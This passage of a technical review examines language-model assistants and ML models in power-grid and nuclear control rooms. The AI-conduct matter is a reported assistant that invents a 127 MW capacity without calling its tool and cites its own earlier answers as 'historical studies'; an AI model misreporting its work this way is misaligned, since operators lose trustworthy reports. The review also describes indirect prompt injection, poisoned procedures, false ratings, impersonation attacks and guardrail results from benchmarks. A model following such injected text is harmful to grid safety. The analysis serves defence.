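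Suppose a crew wants to work tomorrow on one of the two parallel lines from the earlier example, and an operator asks an assistant whether the line can come out of service. The answer should be no, because the other line would have to carry 140 MW, well above its rating of 100 MW. A typical assistant handles the question as follows:

1. The software places the developer's standing instructions and the operator's question in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes.
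2. It searches the utility's records and adds relevant procedures, outage tickets and current alarms.
3. The model writes a tool call, such as a request for a power-flow study with the line open. Other software runs the study and adds the result to the context.
4. The model makes more tool calls if it needs them, then writes a recommendation.

| Text in the context | Usual author | How an outsider could influence it |
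|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Developer | Only by breaking into the software |
| Question | Operator | Through a stolen account, or an email that the operator pastes in |
| Outage tickets | Owners of lines and generators, contractors | By writing in a free-text field |
| Procedures and manuals | Utility, equipment vendors | Through a forged revision or vendor notice |
| Alarms | Monitoring software | Through false readings or altered device descriptions |
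| Tool results | Solvers and databases | By falsifying the data that the tool uses |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The model | Through any manipulated text that it stored earlier |

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the way it predicts the next token separates the developer's instructions from a sentence in a contractor's ticket. Conventional software such as a database can take a command through one channel and the values through another, so that a value never runs as a command. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace prompt injection to the lack of such a separation in language models. Developers put markers around each part of the context, but the model reads the markers as more tokens. Training also teaches models to prioritize the developer's instructions, but an attacker can look for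 wording that overcomes this learned tendency.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that an injected instruction can change which tool the model picks, the values it passes to the tool, or how it interprets the result. In the example, the model might study the wrong line, assume too little load, or describe 140 MW as acceptable.

### Injected instructions and false facts

In direct prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a message to the assistant. In a control room, this usually requires an insider or a stolen account. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in outside content that the assistant later reads, such as a ticket or an email, and so needs no access to the assistant.

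A poisoned reference document is one that an attacker has altered or planted in the library from which the assistant retrieves procedures. It can do more damage than a malicious ticket because it affects every request that retrieves it, perhaps for months. It is also harder to recognise, because an instruction to skip a safety check looks out of place in a contractor's ticket but much like any other step in a procedure.

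A false number in text can mislead an assistant even if the text contains no instructions. Suppose a ticket states that crews have upgraded the second line to 150 MW. The power-flow study will correctly give a flow of 140 MW on that line, and the assistant will recommend the outage because this is below the false rating. A defence that stops the model from following foreign instructions would make no difference, since the model has followed only its developer's instructions. This is the textual counterpart of false data injection, and it can be much easier to carry out because the attacker doesn't need a grid model or control of several meters. The obvious remedy is to take line ratings only from the utility's equipment database.

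*Applying Large Language Models to Power Systems* (Ruan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lists four threats to language models used in power systems: stealing operational data through the model's answers, tampering with its training data or parameters, altering questions or answers, and flooding it with requests until it becomes unavailable. The paper reports no experiments. In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, Li, Yang and Sun (2024) tested whether five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could tell which of 423 news messages reported an incident at a renewable energy facility. The models' accuracy was 89% to 94% on the original messages and 34% to 59% after the researchers appended a short instruction.

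Those accuracy figures understate the attack's success. When the added text told the models to answer no, all five missed every real incident, and their accuracy stayed at 52% only because 52% of the messages reported no incident. The researchers also got the models to reveal confidential grid data contained in their instructions. Developers have since replaced all five models, and the models used no tools in the classification task, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

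### Attacks on a simulated control room

The most detailed test so far concerns a nuclear plant rather than a grid. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a control room in text, with five roles: a senior operator in command, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. One language model plays all five. The attacker can pose as an outsider such as a regulator, impersonate management or maintenance staff, send notices through a compromised vendor, or speak through a compromised AI agent that the team consults. Each session allows up to ten messages, with a summary of the effects after each.

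The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, and an attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them. This measure is better than those in most language-model tests because it doesn't need a second model to judge whether a reply was harmful. High-impact actions also have to pass a simulated approval console, so a careless reply alone is usually not enough for an attack to succeed.

Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models, with the same messages in the same order. They also ran 574 sessions with newly generated attacks against each of two of these models.

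| Model | Safety function lost, recorded attacks | Safety function lost, new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4% | – |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of the four models tested with recorded attacks, but the higher rate of the two tested with new ones. The two sets of sessions are not strictly comparable, because the recorded ones are a selection. Still, a real attacker can adapt when a model replies unexpectedly, unlike a recorded attack. The range of 8.7% to 12.1% therefore probably understates the rate for a determined attacker and is a poor basis for ranking the models.

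Of the 149 recorded sessions, 50 defeated at least one model, 37 defeated exactly one, and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap, and suggest that a panel of different models, each with a veto, might block most attacks. However, the counts are close to what chance would produce. If each model failed independently at its own average rate, about 55 sessions would be expected to defeat at least one model and 0.02 to defeat all four. Each model also faced each session only once, so some failures might not recur in a second run. The result is encouraging for panels, but it doesn't show that each model has its own stable weaknesses.

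The effect of added safeguards varied widely. Lee and colleagues tested ten guardrails, including sender checks, a second approval for serious actions and a lock on forbidden ones. Against new attacks, the full set lowered the loss rate for GPT-5.4-mini from 27.1% to 20.2% but raised it slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 36.4% to 38.5%. This may be because the guardrails act on structured requests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 more often put harmful decisions into ordinary prose.

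The safety adviser's effect differed most sharply between models. With the plant in steady operation and all guardrails on, adding the adviser cut GPT-5.4-mini's loss rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3% to 43.1%. Each rate comes from 72 sessions, enough to make the drop convincing but not the rise. As adviser, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved many requests from impersonators that GPT-5.4-mini vetoed. The effect also depended on the state of the plant. In an accident without guardrails, the adviser raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 23.6% to 40.3% and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 40.8% to 33.3%. A utility would therefore need to test a safeguard with its chosen model, in both normal and emergency conditions, and retest it after changing models.

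The simulator follows simple rules and does not model reactor physics. Of the 149 recorded sessions, 94 begin with a small leak of reactor coolant, and some of those plants might have lost a safety function without an attack. The social side of the attacks carries over best to a grid control room, since grid operators also work with ranks, approvals and written procedures. New attacks that impersonated someone in authority succeeded in 37.8% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5, more than any other strategy. Attempts to extract hidden instructions succeeded in only 9% and 11%, respectively.

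*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on computer network operations, which involve texts similar to a grid operator's, namely tickets, alerts, logs, procedures and chat messages. In each scenario, a model reads one such text and chooses one of six simulated tools, which range from fetching logs to changing a configuration. Half of the 80 attack scenarios contain blunt orders to break the rules, and half contain plausible claims, such as a false statement that a manager has given approval. The study ran all 80 on three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without any defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 67.5% of the blunt cases and 97.5% of the plausible ones.

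These rates are far higher than those in NRT-Bench, but an attack counts as successful in NetInjectBench if the first tool call is unsafe, whereas in NRT-Bench it has to get past the approvals and then cause a failure in the simulated plant. The models tested in NetInjectBench are also smaller. Neither benchmark gives the probability that an attack on a real grid would succeed.

### Errors without an attacker

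Language models often get grid questions wrong even when no input has been manipulated. In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) asked ten models 200 questions without giving them access to tools. Some asked which voltages or line loadings would fall outside operating limits under stated conditions.

| Type of question | Correct, all ten models | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | 31.0% | 60.0% |
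| Network connections | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Operating limits | 21.8% | 62.5% |
| Questions that may rest on a false assumption | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Questions that may lack necessary information | 58.8% | 87.5% |

Seven of the ten models are small, with at most 27 billion parameters, which lowers the averages. But even GPT-5.4, the best of the ten, was wrong on more than a third of the questions about operating limits. The models also tended to answer when they should have declined. They were correct on 78% of the questions that contained enough information and on only 41% of those that did not.

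When Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a verified list of connections, its score on network questions rose from 70% to 97.5%. Most of the questions concerned standard test grids, and without the list the model had relied on its training to answer them. Training would not supply the connections in a utility's private network, so an assistant used there has to look them up.

A solver also helped, though less decisively, in a separate experiment where GPT-5.4 had to choose the best places for small generators on a feeder. It found the best answer in 20% of cases on its own and in 70% with five rounds of feedback from a power-flow solver. A simple rule combined with the same solver found the best answer in 55% of cases and took a fraction of a second, compared with more than seven minutes for GPT-5.4. However, the rule's wrong answers tended to be much further from the best one than GPT-5.4's.

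A language model does not always use the tools it is given. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an assistant for studying new grid connections. When asked how much load one bus could take, the model DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW without calling the tool that calculates such limits. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. In other cases, the assistant cited "historical studies" that were its own results from earlier in the same conversation.

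Retrieval can also introduce errors. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, warn that a retrieved standard may be genuine but apply to another region, voltage level or edition, and that code written by a model can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. Mistakes can also enter the reference data before anyone asks a question. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, first had a model read a plant's control diagrams from a 6,979-page document. Only about half of the connections it reported were right, and the errors would have affected every later answer. The engineers then found that the design software could export the same connections directly, in a form that took less than ten seconds to load.

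A well-formed command can also have an unsafe physical effect. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a rural feeder on which a very small language model sets battery power and limits wind and solar output every 15 minutes. Bahi and Masrur added unit or scale errors to the model's commands. In the worst case, the highest voltage rose to 1.067 times nominal, and seven buses exceeded the 1.05 limit. Every meter was accurate, and no part of the system reported an error.

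Without introduced errors, the same model gave an unsafe command in about 0.02% of steps. In 0.36% of steps, its explanation misstated how much generation the command would cut. An operator who reads only the explanation could then approve a command that cuts a different amount than they expect. Bahi and Masrur trained this model for a single task, so its error rates are weak evidence of how a general-purpose model would perform.

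### Defences on inputs and permissions

NetInjectBench allows a direct comparison of several defences. The table shows how often the three models ended up taking an unsafe action.

| Defence | Blunt attacks | Plausible attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions before the untrusted text | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| The same, with a reminder after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
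| Markers around the untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| Second check by the same model, without the untrusted text | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Check against trusted approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Markers are the simplest way to separate data from instructions. They helped on average, but how well they work depends on how reliably the model follows them. With markers, the rate of unsafe actions was still 49% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 1% for Llama 3.1-8B.

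Stricter designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. In a control room, however, the right action often depends on that text. For example, an assistant that must follow an alarm procedure cannot plan its steps before reading it. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks of this kind and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some defences that enforced strict limits on actions cost up to three times as much to run, and others refused so early that the agent could not do complex work. Wang and colleagues also found that many defences score well on older benchmarks because they suppress outside text, which the tasks in those benchmarks hardly need.

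Source labels record who wrote a text, when they wrote it and which version it is. Software outside the model can then use these labels to determine which sources may authorise an action. The most successful defence in NetInjectBench allows a configuration change only if a separate approval record matches the tool, the device, the exact change and the time window. It does not accept a claim of approval in a ticket. This check stopped all 240 attacks and allowed all 30 legitimate changes.

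The score was perfect largely because the test assumed that no attack had a valid approval record and that the attacker could not create one. The check would fail if an intruder got into the approval system, or if a genuine approval had become unsafe because another line had since failed. Labels also establish where a text came from but not whether it is true, and a real contractor can report the wrong rating by mistake.

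Restricting the tools limits what a misled model can do. The total ban in NetInjectBench left 5% of cases unsafe, probably because the models could still request sensitive network maps, and it blocked every legitimate change. A restriction is less of a drawback when the assistant does not need to change anything. The system that Fu and Gabriel eventually put into service at two gas power plants helps engineers find out why a turbine shut down. It can read alarms and historical data but cannot write to the control system. The language model matches a question to one of eight fixed searches and explains the result, while ordinary software does the searching. If the question fits none of the eight, the assistant declines to answer, and if a component's name is ambiguous, it prompts the engineer to specify which one.

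In a 40-question test, this design scored 94% for correctness, compared with 85% for an earlier version in which the model planned its own searches. The earlier version sometimes answered without searching. Another language model scored the answers, and all the questions concerned one alarm, so the exact difference deserves little weight. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for transmission control rooms, in which an operator must approve any action that changes the system. Even with read-only access, a misled assistant can still cause harm by persuading a person to do the wrong thing.

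Typed commands make the model fill in fixed fields, such as the device, the setting and a value in megawatts, instead of writing free text. The software can then reject an unknown device, a missing field or a value beyond the device's rating. Shamseldein made the assistant ask for missing information instead of guessing it. The share of 15 incomplete requests that it handled correctly rose from 13% to 100%. But it also asked some needless questions, which is partly why it chose the right tool for only 62.5% of complete requests to connect a load.

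Typing would catch some of the unit errors that Bahi and Masrur introduced, such as a kilowatt value in a megawatt field, if the result exceeds the device's rating. It would miss a setting that is twice the correct value but within the rating. Whether such a setting is safe depends on the rest of the grid, which a check of the command's form does not cover. *TwinGridShield* (2026), for example, adds a check of the consequences of an agent's action before it goes ahead.

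Text filters check the model's input and output for suspicious wording. They need few resources, but Wang and colleagues found that they do not reliably protect against sophisticated attacks. In 27 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, the attackers disguised their text, for example by encoding it or blending it into ordinary content. The ticket with the false line rating also contains no suspicious wording for a filter to detect.

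Shamseldein's output filter searches answers for figures such as a number followed by "MW" and adds a warning if the model gave one without calling any analytical tool. It would have flagged the invented 127 MW, but it can miss a figure in unusual phrasing, and it doesn't flag an invented figure if the model has called an analytical tool for something else. Its benefit is also unproven, because in a small test both models called the right tool for every capacity question even with the filter and related safeguards off, so there were no invented figures to catch. Shamseldein suggests tracing each number back to the tool result that produced it. That would expose invented figures, but it wouldn't catch a number that a tool had calculated from a false line rating.

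## Building physical laws into the model

Unlike a ticket or a procedure, a grid state must satisfy physical equations. The power entering each bus must equal the power leaving it, and the voltages must be consistent with the flow on every line. Developers can use these laws to rule out many wrong outputs. The weakest method is to penalise violations during training. A stronger one is to build the laws into the model's structure or into the steps that generate a sample, and the strongest is to repair each output before anyone uses it. Most tests so far involve surrogates and state estimators, and only the work on synthetic grid states involves generative models.

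### Penalties during training

Let sᵢ be the power generated minus the power consumed at bus i, written as a complex number whose real part is active power and whose imaginary part is reactive power. Let Vᵢ be the complex voltage that the model predicts there, and let Yᵢⱼ describe the line between buses i and j (it is the full AC counterpart of the constant bᵢⱼ). The predicted voltages then imply a power imbalance at bus i of

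rᵢ = sᵢ − Vᵢ · conj(Σⱼ YᵢⱼVⱼ),

where conj reverses the sign of the imaginary part. A correct solution has rᵢ = 0 at every bus. For a grid of n buses, the training loss becomes

L = L_data + (λ/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ|²,

where L_data is the ordinary prediction error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) uses this squared form, and other developers use |rᵢ| itself.

The penalty helps because small voltage errors can cause large power errors, as Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*. For example, on a line with a constant of 50 in a grid with a base of 100 MVA, an error of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) in the voltage angle at one end changes the calculated flow by 0.5 per unit, or 50 MW.

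How much the penalty helps in unfamiliar conditions depends on the model. Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, trained three surrogates on grids of 30 to 118 buses and tested them on an unseen 500-bus grid. Training on the mean of |rᵢ| instead of the prediction error reduced the imbalance on the new grid for two of them. It did not help CANOS-PF, the surrogate that Parker attacked, probably because its usual loss already includes a similar penalty. No mixture of small grids did as well as training on the 500-bus grid with the same loss. For CANOS-PF, randomly varying the lines' electrical constants during training helped more, cutting the imbalance by 55% when the training grid had 118 buses.

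Liu, Stiasny and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found almost no benefit from physics penalties. They trained eight networks on the standard 14-bus grid and tested them on 50 versions of it with different line connections. They called an output practically feasible if it passed several tests, one of which allowed a typical imbalance of up to twice the typical load. Even by this lenient standard, only 20.5% of a plain network's outputs were feasible, compared with 19.4% and 21.8% for two networks with physics penalties. When the loads changed as well as the connections, none of the eight networks produced any feasible outputs.

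The three networks in this comparison receive only the loads as input, which do not indicate whether a line has opened. The penalty trained two of them to satisfy the equations of the original grid, which no longer applied once the line opened. More generally, a penalty applies only to the training cases, and nothing checks afterwards whether the outputs satisfy the equations.

### Two estimators with faulty or manipulated readings

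Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a network to calculate the voltage at every bus from the active and reactive power injected at every bus. Its loss is

λ_d·d + λ_p·p + λ_c·c,

with weights that sum to 1. Here d is the squared error in the voltages, and c is the squared error in quantities that should stay constant, such as the voltage at a regulated generator. The physics term p is the squared difference between the currents calculated from the estimated voltages and those calculated from the true voltages. Since current is Y times voltage, for n buses

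p = (1/n) ‖Y(V_est − V_true)‖².

This makes p another measure of the voltage error, one that gives more weight to errors that would change the currents. Computing p requires the true voltages, which are available in simulated training data, and it doesn't test whether the estimate agrees with the power readings.

The table compares the physics-informed network with an equivalent network trained on d alone, both on the 14-bus grid.

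| Training data | Test data | Reduction in mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daily load | Other data from the same set | Up to 57% |
| Shutdown of the generator at bus 2 | Load 9% higher; 18% higher | 24%; 8% |
| Generation at bus 2 up by 40 MW | Load 9% lower; 18% lower | 65%; 33% |
| Short circuit at bus 2 | Short circuits at buses 5, 7 and 12 | 21% on average |
| Ordinary daily load | Manipulated readings at bus 4 or bus 14 | Up to 93% |

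The physics-informed network did better in every test, but its advantage shrank as the load moved further from the training conditions. On a 118-bus grid, its error was 28% lower after an unfamiliar load increase and up to 76% lower with manipulated readings.

The tuning procedure may have favoured the physics-informed network. Falas and colleagues tried 66 combinations of weights, with ten training trials for each. Only one combination corresponds to the plain network, so the physics-informed network was the best of many more attempts. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because they report that under ordinary load the exact weights mattered little as long as the loss was not based on d alone.

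The result for manipulated readings is harder to interpret. The simulated attacker changed the power readings at only one bus, by 10%, then 20%, then 30%. Physical laws are of very little use in detecting this change, because the 14-bus grid has 28 power readings for 27 unknowns, so almost any set of readings, including the manipulated one, describes a possible grid state. More likely, the network learned that loads usually rise and fall together, and it gave less weight to a reading that broke the pattern. If so, it would also give less weight to a real increase in load at a single bus. Falas and colleagues did not test this, nor did they compare their network with conventional state estimation and its bad-data test.

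Za'ter and Hodge (2025), in *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks*, dealt with the sparser metering of local networks. Their model estimates the voltage throughout the feeders of a substation, with direct voltage readings at between 1% and 80% of the points. It passes information only along closed connections and gives more weight to neighbours with a strong electrical link. A penalty also applies to violations of a simplified voltage-drop equation,

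|Vᵢ|² − |Vⱼ|² ≈ 2(RᵢⱼPᵢⱼ + XᵢⱼQᵢⱼ),

where R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, and P and Q are its active and reactive flows. Training starts without the penalty, at the highest meter coverage. The penalty's weight then rises in stages while the coverage falls.

To imitate faults and attacks, Za'ter and Hodge added random noise and a constant bias to up to 6% of the voltage and power measurements. They compared their model with a random forest, a linear regression and another graph network with physics built in. All the models became less accurate, but theirs still had the lowest error at every level of meter coverage. They show these results only in a graph and don't give the size of the noise or bias. Both graph networks lost less accuracy than the other two models, but this could be because they take the grid's layout as an input, not because of the penalty. Za'ter and Hodge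 didn't check this by testing their network without its physics terms. The false readings were also random, which makes them much easier to reject than false data coordinated to obey the physics.

### Constraints inside the model

Some limits are easy to build in exactly. If a generator can produce between p_min and p_max, the last layer of the model can calculate

p = p_min + (p_max − p_min)·σ(u),

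where σ squeezes any number u into the range from 0 to 1. The output then respects the limit whatever the input. To balance supply and demand in the linear approximation, which ignores losses, the software can set the last generator to the total load minus the output of all the others. This balances the total exactly, but every error now falls on one machine, which may exceed its own limit.

The AC equations are too complicated for such a formula, so developers build them in through repeated corrections, as in GENCO and the power-flow module of Huang and colleagues.

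Diffusion models already work in steps, which makes it natural to add a correction to each one. Hoseinpour and Dvorkin (2025), in *Constrained Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Representative Power Flow Datasets*, calculate the total squared imbalance R of the model's current estimate x̂ of the clean state, and then shift the estimate:

x̂′ = x̂ − λₜ∇R(x̂).

The gradient is taken with respect to the noisy state, so it passes through the trained network. This helps keep the corrected estimate close to states that are plausible under the trained model. A similar term corrects values outside their limits. If λₜ is too small, violations remain, and if it is too large, the samples become unrealistic or the calculation unstable.

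On a 24-bus grid, this guidance greatly reduced the largest violations. The standard deviation of the active-power imbalance ranged from 2.2 to 207 MW across the buses without guidance and from 1.4 to 4.9 MW with it. At bus 1, it fell from 207 MW to 4.8 MW. The synthetic data also became slightly more similar to the original data. On a 118-bus grid, the initial violations at most buses were small, and guidance made little difference or slightly increased the average imbalance.

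Despite its smaller violations, the guided synthetic data was still much less useful than the original data. Hoseinpour and Dvorkin trained power-flow surrogates on the original data and on synthetic data generated with and without guidance. For the 118-bus grid, the surrogates' total active-power imbalance was 1.64 per unit with the original data, 3.91 with guided synthetic data and 4.06 with unguided synthetic data, so guidance closed only about 6% of the gap. For the 24-bus grid, it closed about 39%.

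Wang, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Power Flow Data Generation Using Physics-Informed Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, add the physics during training instead, but at every noise level. A noisy grid state cannot satisfy the power-flow equations, so they allow an average imbalance of up to γₜ at step t and penalise only the excess:

L = L_diffusion + η·max(R(xₜ) − γₜ, 0).

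In this formula, R is the average size of the imbalance per bus. The allowance γₜ falls in equal steps as the sampler removes noise. With the standard noise schedule, the imbalance reaches its maximum about halfway through the process that adds noise, so the model learns nothing from the penalty in half of the steps. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to choose a schedule in which the imbalance grows evenly. The table gives the remaining imbalance per bus, converted from per-unit values on the usual base of 100 MVA.

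| Model | 14-bus grid | 30-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion without physics | 25 MVA | 34 MVA |
| Diffusion with the penalty, standard schedule | 11 MVA | 9 MVA |
| Diffusion with the penalty, adjusted schedule | 1.3 MVA | 1.7 MVA |
| GAN with a physics penalty | 0.9 MVA | 1.5 MVA |

The GAN violated the equations least, but in the example shown, its samples did not match the real distribution of a power generator's output well. Low imbalance alone is therefore a poor measure of a generative model, since a model that always produced the same correct state would have no imbalance.

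The remaining violations are small but not negligible. At 1.3 MVA per bus, they total about 18 MVA over 14 buses, or about 7% of the grid's active load. Wang and colleagues say that slight adjustments to load and generation could absorb this, which would mean repairing the samples after they are drawn. Their training loads stayed within 20% of the normal level, and those of Hoseinpour and Dvorkin lay between 80% and 100% of it, so neither study shows how many violations would remain in a heat wave.

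### Repairing the output

Projection replaces a proposed output with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. If P̂ is the proposed generation and F is the set of feasible dispatches, the repaired dispatch is

P* = argmin ½‖P − P̂‖² over all P in F.

Suppose a model proposes 62 MW and 45 MW from two generators to supply a load of 100 MW, and each generator can produce at most 60 MW. The proposal exceeds the first generator's limit and supplies 7 MW too much. Lowering each output by 3.5 MW, to 58.5 and 41.5 MW, gives the nearest point at which the outputs add up to 100 MW. Both values are within the limits, so this point is the projection. Outputs of 60 and 40 MW would also be feasible, but they are further from the proposal.

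If a faulty meter gives the software the wrong load and the true load is 110 MW, the repaired dispatch still satisfies every equation in the software but is 10 MW short. The original proposal of 107 MW would have been only 3 MW short, so the repair makes the dispatch worse. With the correct load, the projection would have given 60 and 50 MW.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, compared penalties with repair for optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest dispatch within the grid's limits. They trained each model on ordinary conditions in a 118-bus grid, then tested it on heavily loaded cases with different operating limits. The table gives the generation error as a share of average output, and the worst line's overload averaged over all cases.

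| Method | Generation error, ordinary → heavy load | Worst overload, ordinary → heavy load | Time per ordinary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear equations** | | | |
| Plain network | 0.7% → 78% | 0.9% → 146% | 0.4 ms |
| Network with penalty | 0.4% → 66% | 0.5% → 212% | 0.5 ms |
| The same, with projection | 0.4% → 13% | 0% → 0% | 4.5 ms |
| Conventional solver | – | – | 420 ms |
| **AC equations** | | | |
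| Plain network | 0.3% → 87% | 0.5% → 124% | 11 ms |
| Network with penalty | 1.1% → 69% | 0.5% → 257% | 11 ms |
| The same, with solver repair | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 564 ms |
| Conventional solver | – | – | 433 ms |

Under heavy load, the penalty did not protect against overloads. In the linear cases, the software also set one generator to balance the total. On average, that generator exceeded its limits by about 1,800 MW with the plain network and 2,840 MW with the penalty.

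Projection removed all the violations and was still far faster than the conventional solver, although the solver's time seems long for a linear problem of this size. The projected dispatches for heavy load cost 3.8% more than the cheapest ones, because projection finds the nearest dispatch within the limits, regardless of cost. The comparison with the unrepaired networks is uneven, because only the projection was given the new limits.

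Solver repair got a perfect score mostly because every test case failed the initial check and the software solved it again by conventional means. This took longer than the separate conventional solver, though differences in software may account for some of the gap. On a 300-bus grid, repair took 1.6 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for the conventional solver, but repair failed in 108 of 1,000 cases. When repair failed, the software returned the unrepaired result, so an operator would need a clear warning.

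*Beyond Accuracy* suggests checking every output and solving again only those that fail. If a share q of the outputs fail, the average time is

t_model + q·t_solver.

With the AC times above, this is 54 ms if one output in ten fails and 444 ms if all fail, which is slightly longer than the solver takes alone. In the 14-bus tests with changed line connections, at least 78% of each network's outputs failed the lenient standard. A utility could therefore lose the speed advantage in an emergency, when it has the most cases to check and the least time.

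Another way to repair predictions uses no solver and takes less computation. Kim and colleagues found the main patterns in correct training solutions and removed the parts of each prediction that didn't fit them. In four models whose systematic errors they had already corrected, this reduced the mean imbalance by a further 38% to 69%. The method needs care in unfamiliar conditions because the patterns come from the training data, and a correct but unusual state may not fit them.

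### Curved constraints and wrong network records

The linear equations and limits define a convex set, so every point on a straight line between two feasible dispatches is also feasible. Such a set has exactly one nearest point to any proposal, and standard software finds it reliably. The AC equations define a curved set that is not convex. For example, a generator that holds its voltage at 1.0 can have any phase angle, so its possible complex voltages form a circle. The midpoint between two of these voltages 90 degrees apart has a magnitude of only 0.71, so it is not feasible. The centre of the circle is equally close to every point on it, so it has no single nearest point. A solver that repairs an AC solution may therefore settle on a feasible point that is farther away than necessary, or fail to find one that exists.

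All these methods also depend on the utility's records of its network. If one of the parallel lines from the earlier example has opened but the records still show it in service, a projection will accept a dispatch that overloads the other line. A network twin that checks commands against the same records would accept it too. Both estimation studies assume that the network layout is known, and Za'ter and Hodge list this as a limitation because real records can miss switching events. A projection can use a corrected record immediately, but a model that learned the old network through a penalty may need retraining.

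## Training and deciding for the worst case

A model's output can obey every physical law and still be wrong, for example when it describes a possible grid state that isn't the actual one. To prepare for such errors, developers can specify a set of changes to the inputs or to the probabilities of future events, look for the most damaging one, and train the model or choose a plan to withstand it. Formal verification tries to prove that no input change in the set leads to an unsafe output. These methods give no assurance about changes outside the set, so they can be useless if the set is poorly chosen.

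### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses that allowed changes can cause:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for the correct answer and Δ for the allowed set. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a batch of examples and calculate how a small change in each input would affect the loss.
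2. Change the inputs, within Δ, in the direction that raises the loss most. Stronger versions take many small steps.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered inputs, keeping the original correct answers.

A linear model f(x) = wᵀx shows the benefit and the cost. If each input can change by up to ε, the largest possible error is

|y − wᵀx| + ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|.

With 100 inputs, weights of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.5. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 would typically change the output by only 0.05, because they largely cancel out. Good results with noisy meters are therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. Training can reduce the second term only by shrinking the weights, including those on informative inputs, so the model also responds less to real changes.

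The usual allowed set lets every input change by up to the same small amount, which suits images better than grid readings. The model gives up accuracy to resist many combinations of changes that the residual test would catch anyway. The set also leaves out coordinated falsifications, which change a few readings by a lot. In the earlier three-meter example, the intruder changed two readings by 0.3, or 15 times a meter's standard deviation. A better set for state estimation would contain changes of the form Hc, limited to the meters that an intruder could plausibly reach. For a demand forecaster, it might contain temperature errors that last a whole afternoon.

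Adversarial training may not help if the attacker adapts to the trained model. Chen and colleagues compared their moving-target defence with adversarially trained detectors. Those detectors were 89% to 99% accurate on a mixture of normal readings and ordinary false data, but they missed every adaptive attack.

Retraining on adversarial examples doesn't always reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) reports that, in an early test on a 9-bus grid, retraining improved both the accuracy and the robustness of a classifier of safe and unsafe states. Perhaps the new examples filled gaps in the training data near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

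Developers can also try to make a model robust without specifying an attack. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a physics-informed state estimator for a 118-bus grid. It is trained only on clean data and learns how much weight to give its data and physics terms. On false data designed to pass the residual test, its mean error was 55% lower than that of a version with fixed weights. This figure compares two physics-informed networks, so it doesn't show whether either would do better than an adversarially trained one.

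### A stability predictor trained only on stable data

The clearest grid example of adversarial training with a generative model began with an attack. *GAN-GRID* (Efatinasab, Azadi and colleagues, 2024) targeted models that predict whether a grid will remain stable. The data came from a simulated four-node grid, with 12 inputs such as participants' reaction times and price sensitivity. The attacker sees only the model's answers. A generator network learned from those answers to produce data that the model would label stable. This took about 6 minutes against a model based on decision trees and 16 minutes against a recurrent network. Both models then labelled about 99% of the generated data stable, although both had been more than 99% accurate on ordinary data.

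The result doesn't prove that the models were wrong, because some combinations of inputs really are stable. Efatinasab, Azadi and colleagues don't report simulating the generated cases to check whether they are. An intruder could hide a grid's instability by replacing its real data with generated data, but would need access to both the data stream and the model's outputs.

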